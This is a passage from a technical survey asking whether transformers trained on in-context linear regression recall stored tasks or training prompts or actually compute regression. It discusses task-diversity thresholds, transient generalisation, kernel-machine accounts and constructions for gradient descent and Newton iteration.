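Storing more task vectors during training would not let recall explain the network's accuracy. In twenty dimensions, the squared distance to the nearest of $n$ random vectors shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/10}$, so going from 10,000 vectors to 32 million cuts the error by a factor of only a little over two. Matching the network would take about $10^{33}$ stored vectors, the same number of examples that a search of the prompt would need.

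The calculation assumes that the network picks a single stored vector. A network that could combine stored vectors freely would not have this limit, because any $w$ can be written exactly as a linear combination of any 20 independent vectors. But to find the coefficients, the network would still have to do the regression, solving the equations $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ with the stored vectors serving only as coordinate axes.

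### Varying the number of training tasks

Garg and colleagues showed that their network did not depend on recall. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked when a network would depend on it. Their tasks had 8 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25, and their prompts contained up to 16 examples. Their main network had the GPT-2 layout with 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on 256 prompts per step. They drew the weight vectors from a standard Gaussian and varied the number of tasks in the training pool, up to about a million ($2^{20}$).

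Each network was tested on tasks from its pool and on new Gaussian tasks, and its predictions were compared with those of the stored-task predictor and ridge regression.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the networks recalled stored tasks. Their error on training tasks was close to that of the stored-task predictor, which has the lowest possible error on those tasks, and they did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. When trained on more tasks, the networks moved away from the stored-task predictor and towards ridge regression on both kinds of task. They became much better than the stored-task predictor on new tasks and somewhat worse on training tasks.

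This change was gradual, but a sharper one appeared when the researchers varied the amount of training. They raised the number of prompts per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024 to train the network more on the same tasks. Among pools of up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), the extra training made networks with the larger pools less like ridge regression. From $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768) upwards, it made networks more like ridge regression, on both training tasks and new ones. Doubling the number of steps instead of the prompts per step gave the same turning point, which Raventós and colleagues call the task diversity threshold.

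The result above the threshold is surprising because ridge regression has a higher average error than recall on prompts from the pool, so the training objective favors recall. This disadvantage remains even with a large pool. By a rough information count, each example supplies about 2.5 bits about which task generated the prompt. Identifying one task out of 64 takes 6 bits, or two to three examples, and identifying one out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, or about six examples. In eight dimensions, six examples still give ridge regression no information about two of the directions.

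More practice on each task should also make recall easier. With 32,768 tasks, the standard run already included about 3,900 prompts per task. With four times as many prompts per task, the network instead moved further towards the method that ignores the pool of training tasks.

### Whether the networks had simply failed to memorise

One less impressive explanation is that the networks would have turned to recall if they had trained for longer. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smaller, four-layer network, whose threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. They trained it for eight times the standard amount, and the threshold did not move. Below the threshold, the network's predictions on new tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the number of training steps before the predictions came closest to ridge regression grew roughly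 as the square root of the number of tasks. Above that size, the distance from ridge regression kept falling until training ended, past the point where this pattern predicts it would start to rise. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the explanation, since every run was finite and the size of the training steps shrank to zero by the end.

The networks may instead have stored the tasks imprecisely, in a way that happened to help with new ones. This resembles Chollet's picture of a continuous database. To test it, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector with a Gaussian distribution centered on it, and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. This smoothed predictor did better than the original, but the networks did better still.

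Another test used new tasks made by moving gradually from one stored vector to another while keeping the vector's length typical. The task at the midpoint is far from both stored vectors. With 32 training tasks, the network did as badly there as the stored-task predictor. With 1,024, it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression along the whole path.

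The effect of dimension also counts against any method that covers the space with stored vectors, because the number of vectors needed grows exponentially with the dimension. The threshold grew only about linearly, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. With about a million tasks, the networks stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the stored-task predictor fell further behind as the dimension increased.

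Raventós and colleagues also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal. Networks trained on enough of these tasks matched the optimal predictor for that distribution instead, so ridge regression is not just what a transformer does by default. The networks had learned the distribution from the finite pool of training tasks.

Memory plays some part. Making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, so a network with more room to store tasks needed a more varied pool before it stopped recalling them. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Raventós and colleagues suspect that ordinary training contains some implicit pressure of the same kind.

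Garg and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 vectors, which is below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in 8 dimensions and further below the one in 16. The two findings are compatible, because networks trained on a number of tasks between 64 and the threshold can already do well on new tasks. But Garg and colleagues used a quarter as many training prompts as Raventós and colleagues, and their network might have shifted towards recall with more training.

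### Generalisation that fades

Researchers first studied this kind of drift closely in image classification. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and in every prompt some of the eight examples showed the same character as the ninth. The network could therefore copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training.

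To find out whether the model copied labels from the prompt or recalled them from training, Singh and colleagues tested it on prompts that gave the characters new labels at random. Accuracy on these prompts rose and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. Earlier work with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, but Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. The decline is odd because copying from the prompt already solved the training task completely. Training on more classes of character slowed the decline, using deeper networks did not prevent it, and penalizing large weights seemed to stop it.

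The ability that faded in this experiment, searching the prompt for a matching picture, was itself a form of lookup, and recall of stored labels replaced it. Regression allows a cleaner test because recall there competes with a calculation.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked two-layer networks through training on the 8-dimensional problem, with a noise variance of 0.125. They credit Panwar and colleagues with first noticing the effect in regression. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the stored-task predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended up between the two.

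In networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised in their training tasks. A researcher would therefore conclude that such a network generalises if they tested it halfway through training, but that it recalls stored tasks if they tested it at the end.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They borrow a formula from Bayesian statistics, in which the relative support for two solutions changes with the number of training samples $n$. If $L$ is a solution's loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity, the log-odds in favour of ridge regression are approximately

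$$n\,(L_{\text{stored}} - L_{\text{ridge}}) + (\lambda_{\text{stored}} - \lambda_{\text{ridge}}) \log n.$$

For a pool of intermediate size, recall has the lower loss but is the more complex solution. The first term is negative and its magnitude grows in proportion to $n$, while the second is positive and grows only as $\log n$, so the preferred solution changes from ridge regression to recall as $n$ increases. For example, with a made-up complexity gap of 50 and loss gap of 0.01, the switch comes at about 55,000 samples. A larger pool shrinks the loss gap, because the stored-task predictor becomes more like ridge regression. If the gap falls to 0.001, the switch comes at about 670,000 samples.

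To check the explanation, the researchers estimated each network's complexity from how much the loss rises when its weights change slightly. For networks that recalled stored tasks, the estimate grew with the number of tasks, and it exceeded the estimate for the ridge-like networks at about the pool size where the detours began. But it stopped growing above 32 tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and it may mean that the networks stored the larger pools incompletely.

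The formula also implies that, with enough training, recall always replaces ridge regression. But in the experiments, networks above the threshold never switched from ridge regression to recall. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible reasons, and leave the question open. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and it applies to networks trained by gradient descent only by analogy.

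Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two effects in regression, classification and a task of guessing the mix of balls in an urn. Networks given the same amount of training moved from recall to generalisation as the number of tasks increased. When the number of tasks was fixed at an intermediate level, more training moved them from generalisation to recall. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) also identified distinct phases of this kind and found that in-context learning faded.

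Wurgaft and colleagues modelled each network's output as a weighted average of the recalling and generalising predictors. The weights come from a trade-off between loss and complexity, much like the one Carroll and colleagues describe. With three fitted constants, the model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their parameters. It also implied that the time before networks shift from generalising to recalling grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

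The two groups disagree about what to call the result, but this doesn't affect the evidence about lookup. Raventós and colleagues call ridge regression above the threshold non-Bayesian, since an ideal reasoner who knew the pool would not use it. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that training resembles Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, with simpler predictors more probable at the start. On either account, a network partway through the transition can mix recall and calculation, so it may not be possible to classify it as doing only one of them.

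### How widely the tasks are spread

A pool can contain many tasks that are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of the tasks as well as their number. Each task was a weight vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the tasks lay on the surface of a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one fixed direction. A 15° cap contains only vectors within 15° of that direction, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere. They tested the trained networks on tasks from narrow bands at every angle from that direction.

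Networks trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did well everywhere, including almost directly opposite the centre of the cap. The transition stayed near 120° in other dimensions and for networks with two, three or ten layers, but moved to about 135° when the outputs were noisy.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap cannot generalise to tasks outside the cap, because it assigns zero probability to every vector outside it. For a task directly opposite the centre of a 120° cap, the closest vector in the cap is 60° away. Using that vector gives a mean squared error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the networks generalised because training did not fully optimise their objective.

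A 120° cap, however, covers most of a sphere. It covers 75% of the surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most of the surface lies near the equator. The networks extended their method to a region with no training tasks, but that region was smaller than the one they trained on.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new ones. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap handled new tasks everywhere.

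The middle outcome resembles what Chollet calls "local generalization". Those networks succeeded on vectors that were not in their training data, so they did not just recall individual vectors, but their method depended on the region the training tasks came from. When the prompt contained few examples, this dependence made networks trained on narrow caps more accurate than least squares on tasks from the same cap. Success on new tasks therefore doesn't establish a general method unless some of those tasks lie well away from the training tasks.

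*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of this for linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax. The training tasks lie in several low-dimensional subspaces (flat slices through the space of weight vectors). The paper proves that the trained model generalises to every task that can be built by adding and scaling training tasks (their span), even in regions that the training distribution never reaches. Outside that span the model fails, and the error depends on the angle. But the span cannot fully explain the 120° transition, because even a 15° cap contains ten independent vectors and so spans the entire space.

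### Theories of the transition

The other theories of 2026 mostly concern simpler models, for which researchers can calculate when each method should appear. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) gives the most explicit one. Each task is a topic, defined by fixed probabilities for the words in a small vocabulary, and each training document is a series of words drawn at random from one topic. A model can recall the topics and identify which one a new document comes from, or it can estimate the probabilities from the word counts in the prompt without using them.

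The amount of data each method needs follows from how many numbers the model has to learn. Recalling $D$ topics over a vocabulary of $K$ words takes about $DK$ numbers. A general rule for turning counts into predictions takes about $K^2$, however many topics there are. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is about 16,000 numbers for recall and 1,000 for the rule. With enough topics, the model learns the general rule first, and recall replaces it once the number of training words far exceeds $DK$. The interval between these two stages widens as topics are added. One-layer transformers followed the predicted curves, which had no fitted constants.

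If the same count carried over to regression, lack of data could not explain why the networks of Raventós and colleagues stayed with ridge regression, and the cause would have to be something about the network or its training. A pool of 32,768 tasks in 8 dimensions contains about 262,000 numbers, and the standard training run supplied about 2 billion outputs, nearly 8,000 for each number.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They traced which parts of the network recall the training chains and which carry out a general method that also works on new chains. They found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower one, the parts that recall chains develop first, and the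 network never learns the best general method. Between the two, the network learns the general method first but later switches to recall, after a delay that grows steeply as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store and retrieve any of the chains reliably, and it continues to generalise.

This would answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open, at least for Markov chains: generalisation stops fading when the pool of training tasks exceeds what the network can store. It also fits the finding that larger networks have higher thresholds in regression. On this account, a network may generalise permanently partly because it cannot memorise the pool. Its method would still not be recall, but a larger network trained on the same pool could behave differently.

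For regression itself, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derived the exact course of training for a single layer of linear attention. With few tasks, the error on new tasks rises as training continues, and with many it falls steadily. Each task appears in only one training prompt in their model, so the result cannot distinguish memorizing tasks from memorizing whole prompts. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that more varied tasks narrow the gap between old and new tasks in two quite different learners, one of which is a kernel method. This suggests that such a transition does not require a network that learns on its own how to do regression.

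The same architecture can therefore produce either result. The task-recall version of the lookup account fits the eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues well when it is trained on 64 tasks, but fails when it is trained on 32,768, even if the account allows for blurred memories. Near-optimal prediction on familiar tasks does not distinguish these cases, and a test on new tasks distinguishes them only for the network at that point in training. To interpret near-optimal prediction as evidence for or against recall, one has to know how many tasks the training data contained, how widely they were spread and how long the network trained on them.

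## Recall and interpolation of stored training prompts

A network could also store whole training prompts with their answers and use them to answer new prompts. Garg and colleagues call the chance that training included a prompt similar to a test prompt "astronomically low". In their setup, the inputs of a prompt with 40 examples contain 800 numbers, and a rough count supports their claim.

A table that recorded only the sign of each of the 800 coordinates would need $2^{800}$ entries, or about $10^{241}$. Ignoring the order of the examples would reduce this to about $10^{193}$. Training uses only 32 million prompts, so nearly every entry would be empty in either case. Even a full table would be far too coarse, because two prompts with the same signs can have very different answers.

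Copying the answer of the closest stored prompt works no better. The squared distance between two random lists of 800 standard Gaussian numbers averages 1,600. The closest of 32 million stored prompts would be at a squared distance of about 1,200, which is further away than a list of 800 zeros. The network also can't store all its training data, which contains about 27 billion random numbers, or nearly 3,000 for each of the network's 9.5 million parameters.

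The philosopher Ned Block described a table of this kind in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a list of all sensible conversations up to a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence, and concluded that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Critics replied that nobody could build the machine, because the list would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Block's argument survives this objection because it only requires that the machine be conceivable. Size is decisive for the regression network, however, because the question there is what a particular trained system does, and that system can't use a table too large for it to store.

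### A kernel machine that stores whole prompts

The count rules out methods that need a close match. Kernel regression can combine thousands of stored answers, with positive and negative weights, even if none of the stored prompts resembles the new one. Turnbull and Simon studied this possibility. They write each prompt as one long list $z = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_L, y_L, x_q)$ and store $n$ such lists with their answers. The prediction for a new prompt is

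$$\hat f(z) = k_z^\top (K + \delta I)^{-1} Y.$$

This is the formula for kernel regression on the examples in a prompt, except that whole stored prompts replace the examples and their answers $Y$ replace the outputs. The similarity function is fixed, so the machine cannot develop its own internal representation of the problem.

In the main experiment, the inputs have 5 dimensions and each prompt contains 7 examples, so a prompt is a list of 47 numbers. The noise variance is 0.1. All the stored prompts come from a pool of 16 tasks, and the researchers test the machine on those tasks and on new Gaussian tasks.

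With few stored prompts, the machine predicts as if every task's weight vector were the average of the 16 training weight vectors. As the number of prompts grows, its error on new tasks falls close to that of ridge regression. With still more prompts, its predictions move towards the nearest stored tasks, and its error on new tasks rises to that of the stored-task predictor. Its error on the 16 training tasks falls throughout.

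The experiment stopped at 50,000 stored prompts, and the curves from there to $10^{12}$ prompts come from theory. To observe the last stage, Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. When such a network is very wide, it behaves like a kernel machine, but it can train on billions of prompts because it doesn't have to store them. On a problem with 4 dimensions and 8 tasks, its error on new tasks was lowest after about a million prompts and was rising again after about ten million.

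### Why generalisation comes before recall

The explanation depends on the order in which a kernel machine learns the parts of a function. With enough data, the machine converges to the average answer given the prompt, which for a fixed pool of tasks is the stored-task predictor. One can write this predictor as a sum of polynomials in the prompt's numbers. These kernels first learn the low-degree polynomials, which multiply only a few of the numbers together.

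A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. Suppose the pool contains only two tasks, with weights 1 and −1, and let $S = \sum_i x_i y_i$. The stored-task predictor then simplifies to

$$\text{prediction} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\right) x_q.$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. With many examples, $S$ is large, so the estimated weight is close to 1 or −1, whatever the true weight.

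The simplest useful approximation replaces the curve with a straight line, $aS$, which gives the prediction $a \sum_i x_i y_i x_q$. Each term multiplies three numbers from the prompt, so the prediction is a polynomial of degree three. For inputs of variance 1 and $L$ examples, the best-fitting line for the two training tasks has slope $a = 1/(L + 2 + \sigma^2)$.

The line fits the training tasks less closely than the full stored-task predictor, but it is much more accurate on new tasks. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the line gives an average estimate of 0.98 on a stored task with weight 1. On a new task with weight 0.5, the line gives 0.49 and the full predictor gives 1. On a new task with weight 3, the line gives 2.93 and the full predictor again gives 1.

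The same thing happens in $d$ dimensions. If the pool has mean zero and equal spread in every direction, the third-degree approximation is, apart from a small correction for noise,

$$\frac{1}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

This is the averaging rule that Garg and colleagues used as a baseline, with a different constant factor. It depends on the training pool only through the mean and covariance of the weight vectors. Higher-degree terms depend on finer features of the pool, such as skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are), and with enough of these terms the predictor can distinguish the individual stored tasks.

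Ridge regression is the optimal rule for Gaussian tasks. Because a Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, ridge regression lacks the terms that come from the finer features of a finite task pool, and is approximately the stored-task predictor cut off at degree three. Turnbull and Simon conclude that a network that generalises in this setting is underfitting the stored-task predictor.

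The theory predicts that the shape of the task pool matters more than its size. To test this, a random-feature network was trained on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and equal spread in every direction, with 96 examples per prompt. It predicted new tasks almost perfectly and showed no sign of recall after about a billion prompts.

They also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions. With an ordinary random pool, the networks approached ridge regression and then drifted towards recall. When the researchers adjusted the 256 vectors to remove their skewness and excess kurtosis, the networks kept generalising until training ended. When 30% of the excess kurtosis remained, the drift started later than with the ordinary pool. The task-number threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to large random pools being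 closer to Gaussian.

### How close the kernel machine comes

Turnbull and Simon show that a predictor can have a nearly optimal error curve on new tasks even if its every output is a weighted sum of stored answers. Such a curve alone is therefore not enough to support the common inference that a network works in some other way. How much this matters for Garg and colleagues' transformer depends on whether such a predictor could match the transformer's accuracy.

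The main kernel experiment used an easier task than usual. The researchers adjusted the inputs within each prompt so that $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ was always the same multiple of the identity. Ridge regression then has to invert the same matrix for every prompt, which only means dividing by a constant. This makes ridge regression exactly a polynomial of degree three, which is the kind of function the kernel machine learns early.

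The kernel also had part of the solution built in. Its formula is

$$K(z,z') = \left(e^{-\|c-c'\|^2/2s^2} + e^{-\|c+c'\|^2/2s^2}\right) x_q \cdot x_q',$$

where $c$ is the prompt without its query and $s$ is a width. The factor $x_q \cdot x_q'$ makes every prediction a linear function of the query, however little data the machine has stored. The sum of two exponentials makes use of the fact that changing the sign of all the inputs and outputs leaves the task unchanged. Turnbull and Simon chose this kernel because general-purpose ones need far more data. They checked that several general-purpose kernels favour the same polynomials in the same order, and they expect those kernels to behave alike given enough prompts.

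Without the adjustment to the inputs, the match is less close. In a test with 4 dimensions, 4 examples and 8 tasks, a random-feature version of the machine beat the stored-task predictor on new tasks after about 4,000 prompts, but its error stayed well above ridge regression's.

Garg and colleagues used $L = 40$ examples in $d = 20$ dimensions. Turnbull and Simon estimate that a kernel machine needs about $L^2d^2/2$ prompts to learn the third-degree terms, which at this size is 320,000 prompts, or 1% of the transformer's training data. But those terms capture only a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the correct answer. This leaves an error of about 0.34, the same as the rescaled averaging rule, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer.

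Higher-degree terms can reduce the error by correcting for the uneven spread of the inputs. In the limit of many dimensions, with twice as many examples as dimensions and no noise, the lowest possible errors for degrees 3, 5 and 7 are 1/3, 1/7 and 1/15. The error roughly halves with each increase of two in degree, so matching the transformer takes a polynomial of about degree 21.

A kernel machine would need a very large number of prompts to get that far. Turnbull and Simon estimate that, in a problem with 8 dimensions and 15 examples, the fifth-degree terms begin to appear only after at least 100 times as many prompts as the third-degree terms require. If the same ratio held in 20 dimensions, the kernel machine would use up all 32 million of the transformer's training prompts before learning any fifth-degree terms. This extrapolation is rough, and a kernel designed for the purpose could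 learn faster, but the estimate makes a general-purpose kernel over whole prompts an implausible model of the transformer Garg and colleagues trained.

### Learners that adapt their features

A network that learns its own features may need less data than one with fixed features. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* compares two one-layer attention models on tasks where the output is a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. The "kernel learner" passes each input through a fixed set of 559 functions before attention, while the "feature learner" applies attention to the 32 original coordinates and then learns a curve for the output.

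Both models were trained on prompts from 24 tasks. The table gives their squared errors, scaled so that always answering with the average has an error of 1.

| Training prompts | Model | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature learner | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel learner | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

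With more data, the kernel learner overtook the feature learner on the training tasks but remained much worse on new ones. Neither did well on new tasks, partly because 24 weight vectors cannot span 32 dimensions.

The feature learner also makes better use of long prompts. In theory, with $d$-dimensional inputs, the kernel learner needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to recover the degree-$k$ part of the curve, or about a thousand for a quadratic part in 32 dimensions, while the feature learner needs on the order of $d$ examples to recover all parts at once.

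This is only indirect evidence about Turnbull and Simon's machine. The kernel learner is an attention layer with fixed inputs. Like any ridge regression on fixed features, it is mathematically equivalent to a weighted sum over its training prompts, although nobody designed it to store them. The feature learner is also less adaptable than its name suggests, since the only nonlinear part it learns is a curve with one input and one output. The comparison shows that fixed features can hurt performance, but it does not measure the advantage of a full transformer.

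### Whether fitting a polynomial is lookup

A defender of the lookup account could accept all these limits and still point to the three stages of the kernel machine. At every stage, the machine stores prompts, compares a new prompt with them and adds up their answers. If this counts as lookup, some forms of lookup generalise to new tasks.

The stored prompts play different roles at different stages. During the middle stage of the one-dimensional example, the machine in effect estimates a single number, the slope $a$. It could then delete every stored prompt and predict just as well. It could have learned the same slope from another pool with the same mean and variance, such as one with weights of −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2.

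In the last stage, it matters which tasks are stored. A machine trained on weights of 1 and −1 pulls its estimate for every new task towards 1 or −1, and one trained on the other pool pulls it towards −2, 0 or 2. "Lookup" is a good name for this stage, because changing the stored items changes the answers accordingly, but a poor one for the middle stage, where the prompts only supply data for fitting a general rule. The prediction formula is the same in both stages, so it can't be used to tell whether a machine is looking answers up.

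A kernel can also perform the regression itself. Let $g(z)$ be the least-squares prediction for a prompt $z$, and define the similarity of two prompts as $g(z)\,g(z')$. With no noise and no penalty, a machine with this kernel needs only one stored prompt to reproduce the least-squares prediction exactly for any new prompt, provided that the stored prompt has enough examples and a nonzero answer. The prediction is still a weighted stored answer, but computing the weight requires the regression.

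### Domingos's claim about all trained networks

Pedro Domingos makes a much broader claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). He argues that deep networks are approximately equivalent to kernel machines, which he describes as a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". Each training example for a regression transformer is a whole prompt, so the claim would seem to imply that every such transformer stores its training prompts.

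The theorem behind the claim follows from the chain rule. A training step changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on the training items. The effect on the output for another input $z$ depends on how far the two outputs respond to the same parameters. Domingos measures this with the kernel

$$K_t(z,z_n) = \nabla_\theta f_t(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_t(z_n),$$

where $f_t$ is the network at time $t$ and $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast an output changes with each parameter. Adding up the effects of infinitely small steps on $N$ training items gives

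$$f_T(z) = f_0(z) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int_0^T \ell'_n(t)\,K_t(z,z_n)\,dt.$$

Here $\ell'_n(t)$ is the slope of the loss on item $n$, which for squared error is proportional to the network's current mistake on that item. The final output is therefore the initial output plus a contribution from every training item.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that Domingos's formula does not describe a kernel machine in the usual sense. In a kernel machine, each training item has the same weight for every query, but when Domingos writes his formula with a single kernel for the whole of training, the weights depend on the query. Bell and colleagues describe the result as an ensemble of kernel machines, with no single kernel to analyse. They also found that training steps of practical size depart noticeably from the infinitely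 small steps in the theorem.

They derive an exact kernel machine for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The derivation works because the slope of that loss, measured at the network's final log-probabilities, stays constant during training. With squared error, the slope changes whenever the network's errors change, so the derivation does not cover the regression transformers.

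Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, defend the approach and extend it to training with random batches and to Adam, a widely used optimiser. Their formula describes the expected output, with an error proportional to the step size. They interpret it as a form of memory, in which the parameters store information from the training items and the network retrieves it using learned similarities. But they measure similarity by how the outputs respond to changes in the parameters, so two inputs can be far apart and still count as similar. They also note that the equivalence with a fixed kernel holds for infinitely wide networks but fails at finite width.

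The formula implies little about lookup, as ordinary linear regression shows. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that a linear model trained by gradient descent satisfies it exactly, with the inner product of two inputs as the kernel. If the weights start at zero, the final weight vector is a linear combination of the training inputs, and one can then discard the data and keep only the vector. With enough noiseless data, the vector is exactly right, and so are its predictions at any distance from the training inputs.

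Courtois and colleagues also trained networks to read a row of 128 zeros and ones and output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A simple algorithm solves this task. One network, whose structure followed the algorithm, trained on rows with 10 ones and had an error of only $10^{-7}$ on rows with 20. A larger network with extra layers learned a different solution, and its error rose from about $10^{-3}$ on rows with 10 ones to $10^{-2}$ on rows with 20. The researchers see such failures on harder tasks as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate their training data. But his argument also covers the network that found the algorithm.

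With the approximations needed for practical training, the formula also applies to both of Raventós and colleagues' regression networks, the one that recalled its 64 training tasks and the one that learned ridge regression from 32,768. It expresses each prediction in terms of the training prompts that shaped the parameters, which is compatible with both recall and ridge regression.

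## Which algorithm the network computes

Several quite different algorithms can produce the same least-squares predictions, and a transformer could in principle run any of them.

### Different routes to the same answer

Suppose a prompt pairs the input (2, 0) with the output 4 and the input (0, 1) with the output 3, then ends on the query (2, 1). Writing $S$ for $X^\top X$, the examples give

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix}8\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

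Direct inversion divides 8 by 4 and 3 by 1. The weights are (2, 3) and the prediction is 7.

Gradient descent avoids the division. It starts from zero weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(S w_t - X^\top y).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, the first step gives the weights (1.6, 0.6). Each step removes 80% of the remaining error in the first weight but only 20% in the second, because the examples extend less far in the second direction.

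Newton iteration, in the version used for inverting matrices, improves an approximation $M$ to the inverse of $S$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y.$$

Each iteration squares the remaining fraction of the error, so for the second weight this fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.64, then 0.41, then 0.17. If the iteration starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, its starting weights are those of gradient descent after one step, and its weights after $k$ iterations are exactly those of gradient descent after $2^k$ steps.

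| Newton iterations | Gradient steps | Diagonal of $M$ (Newton only) | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200, 0.200 | 1.60, 0.60 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.240, 0.360 | 1.92, 1.08 | 4.92 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.250, 0.590 | 2.00, 1.77 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.250, 0.832 | 2.00, 2.50 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.250, 0.972 | 2.00, 2.92 | 6.92 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.250, 0.999 | 2.00, 3.00 | 7.00 |

A method that takes in one example at a time goes through different weights. With a ridge penalty of 0.01, they are (1.995, 0) after the first example and (1.995, 2.970) after the second. Another method skips the weights and calculates how much each example's output should count toward the prediction. Here both outputs count once, so the prediction is 4 + 3 = 7.

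The final prediction cannot distinguish these methods. They differ in their intermediate values, and in what they predict if they stop early.

### Proofs that suitable weights exist

Akyürek and colleagues constructed weights by hand to show that a transformer can run at least some of these methods. They showed that one layer can copy numbers between positions, multiply them, divide them, or add them in fixed proportions. A fixed number of such layers can carry out one gradient step on one example, or update a ridge regression solution to include one more example.

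These constructions need additional layers for each example, so 40 examples would take more than 40 layers. The trained network that Akyürek and colleagues studied has 16.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, gave a construction that processes all the examples at once, with one gradient step per layer and at most three attention heads in each. It approximates ridge regression, or least squares when the penalty is zero, to any chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. The number of layers is

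$$L = \left\lceil 2\kappa \,\ln\!\left(\frac{B_x B_w}{2\varepsilon}\right)\right\rceil + 1.$$

$B_x$ and $B_w$ limit the size of the inputs and weights. Without a penalty, $\kappa$ is the condition number of $S$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the small example, $\kappa$ is 4. The second-to-last layer of the constructed network holds the estimated weight vector.

Forty Gaussian inputs in twenty dimensions typically have a condition number of around 30. For an error of at most 1% of the largest permitted answer, the formula then gives well over 200 layers, while Garg and colleagues' network has 12. The formula's number is sufficient, but a cleverer design may need far fewer layers.

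In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved by construction that $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations, so a 12-layer network could run four. But the 12-layer network they trained predicted as accurately as about 21 iterations, so it must use a more compact method than their construction. Their construction and that of Bai and colleagues both replace the softmax with a simpler function.

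The proofs show that transformers can perform regression by calculation. They don't show that training produces the weights constructed in the proofs, and the layer counts suggest that it produces different ones.

### One attention layer and one gradient step

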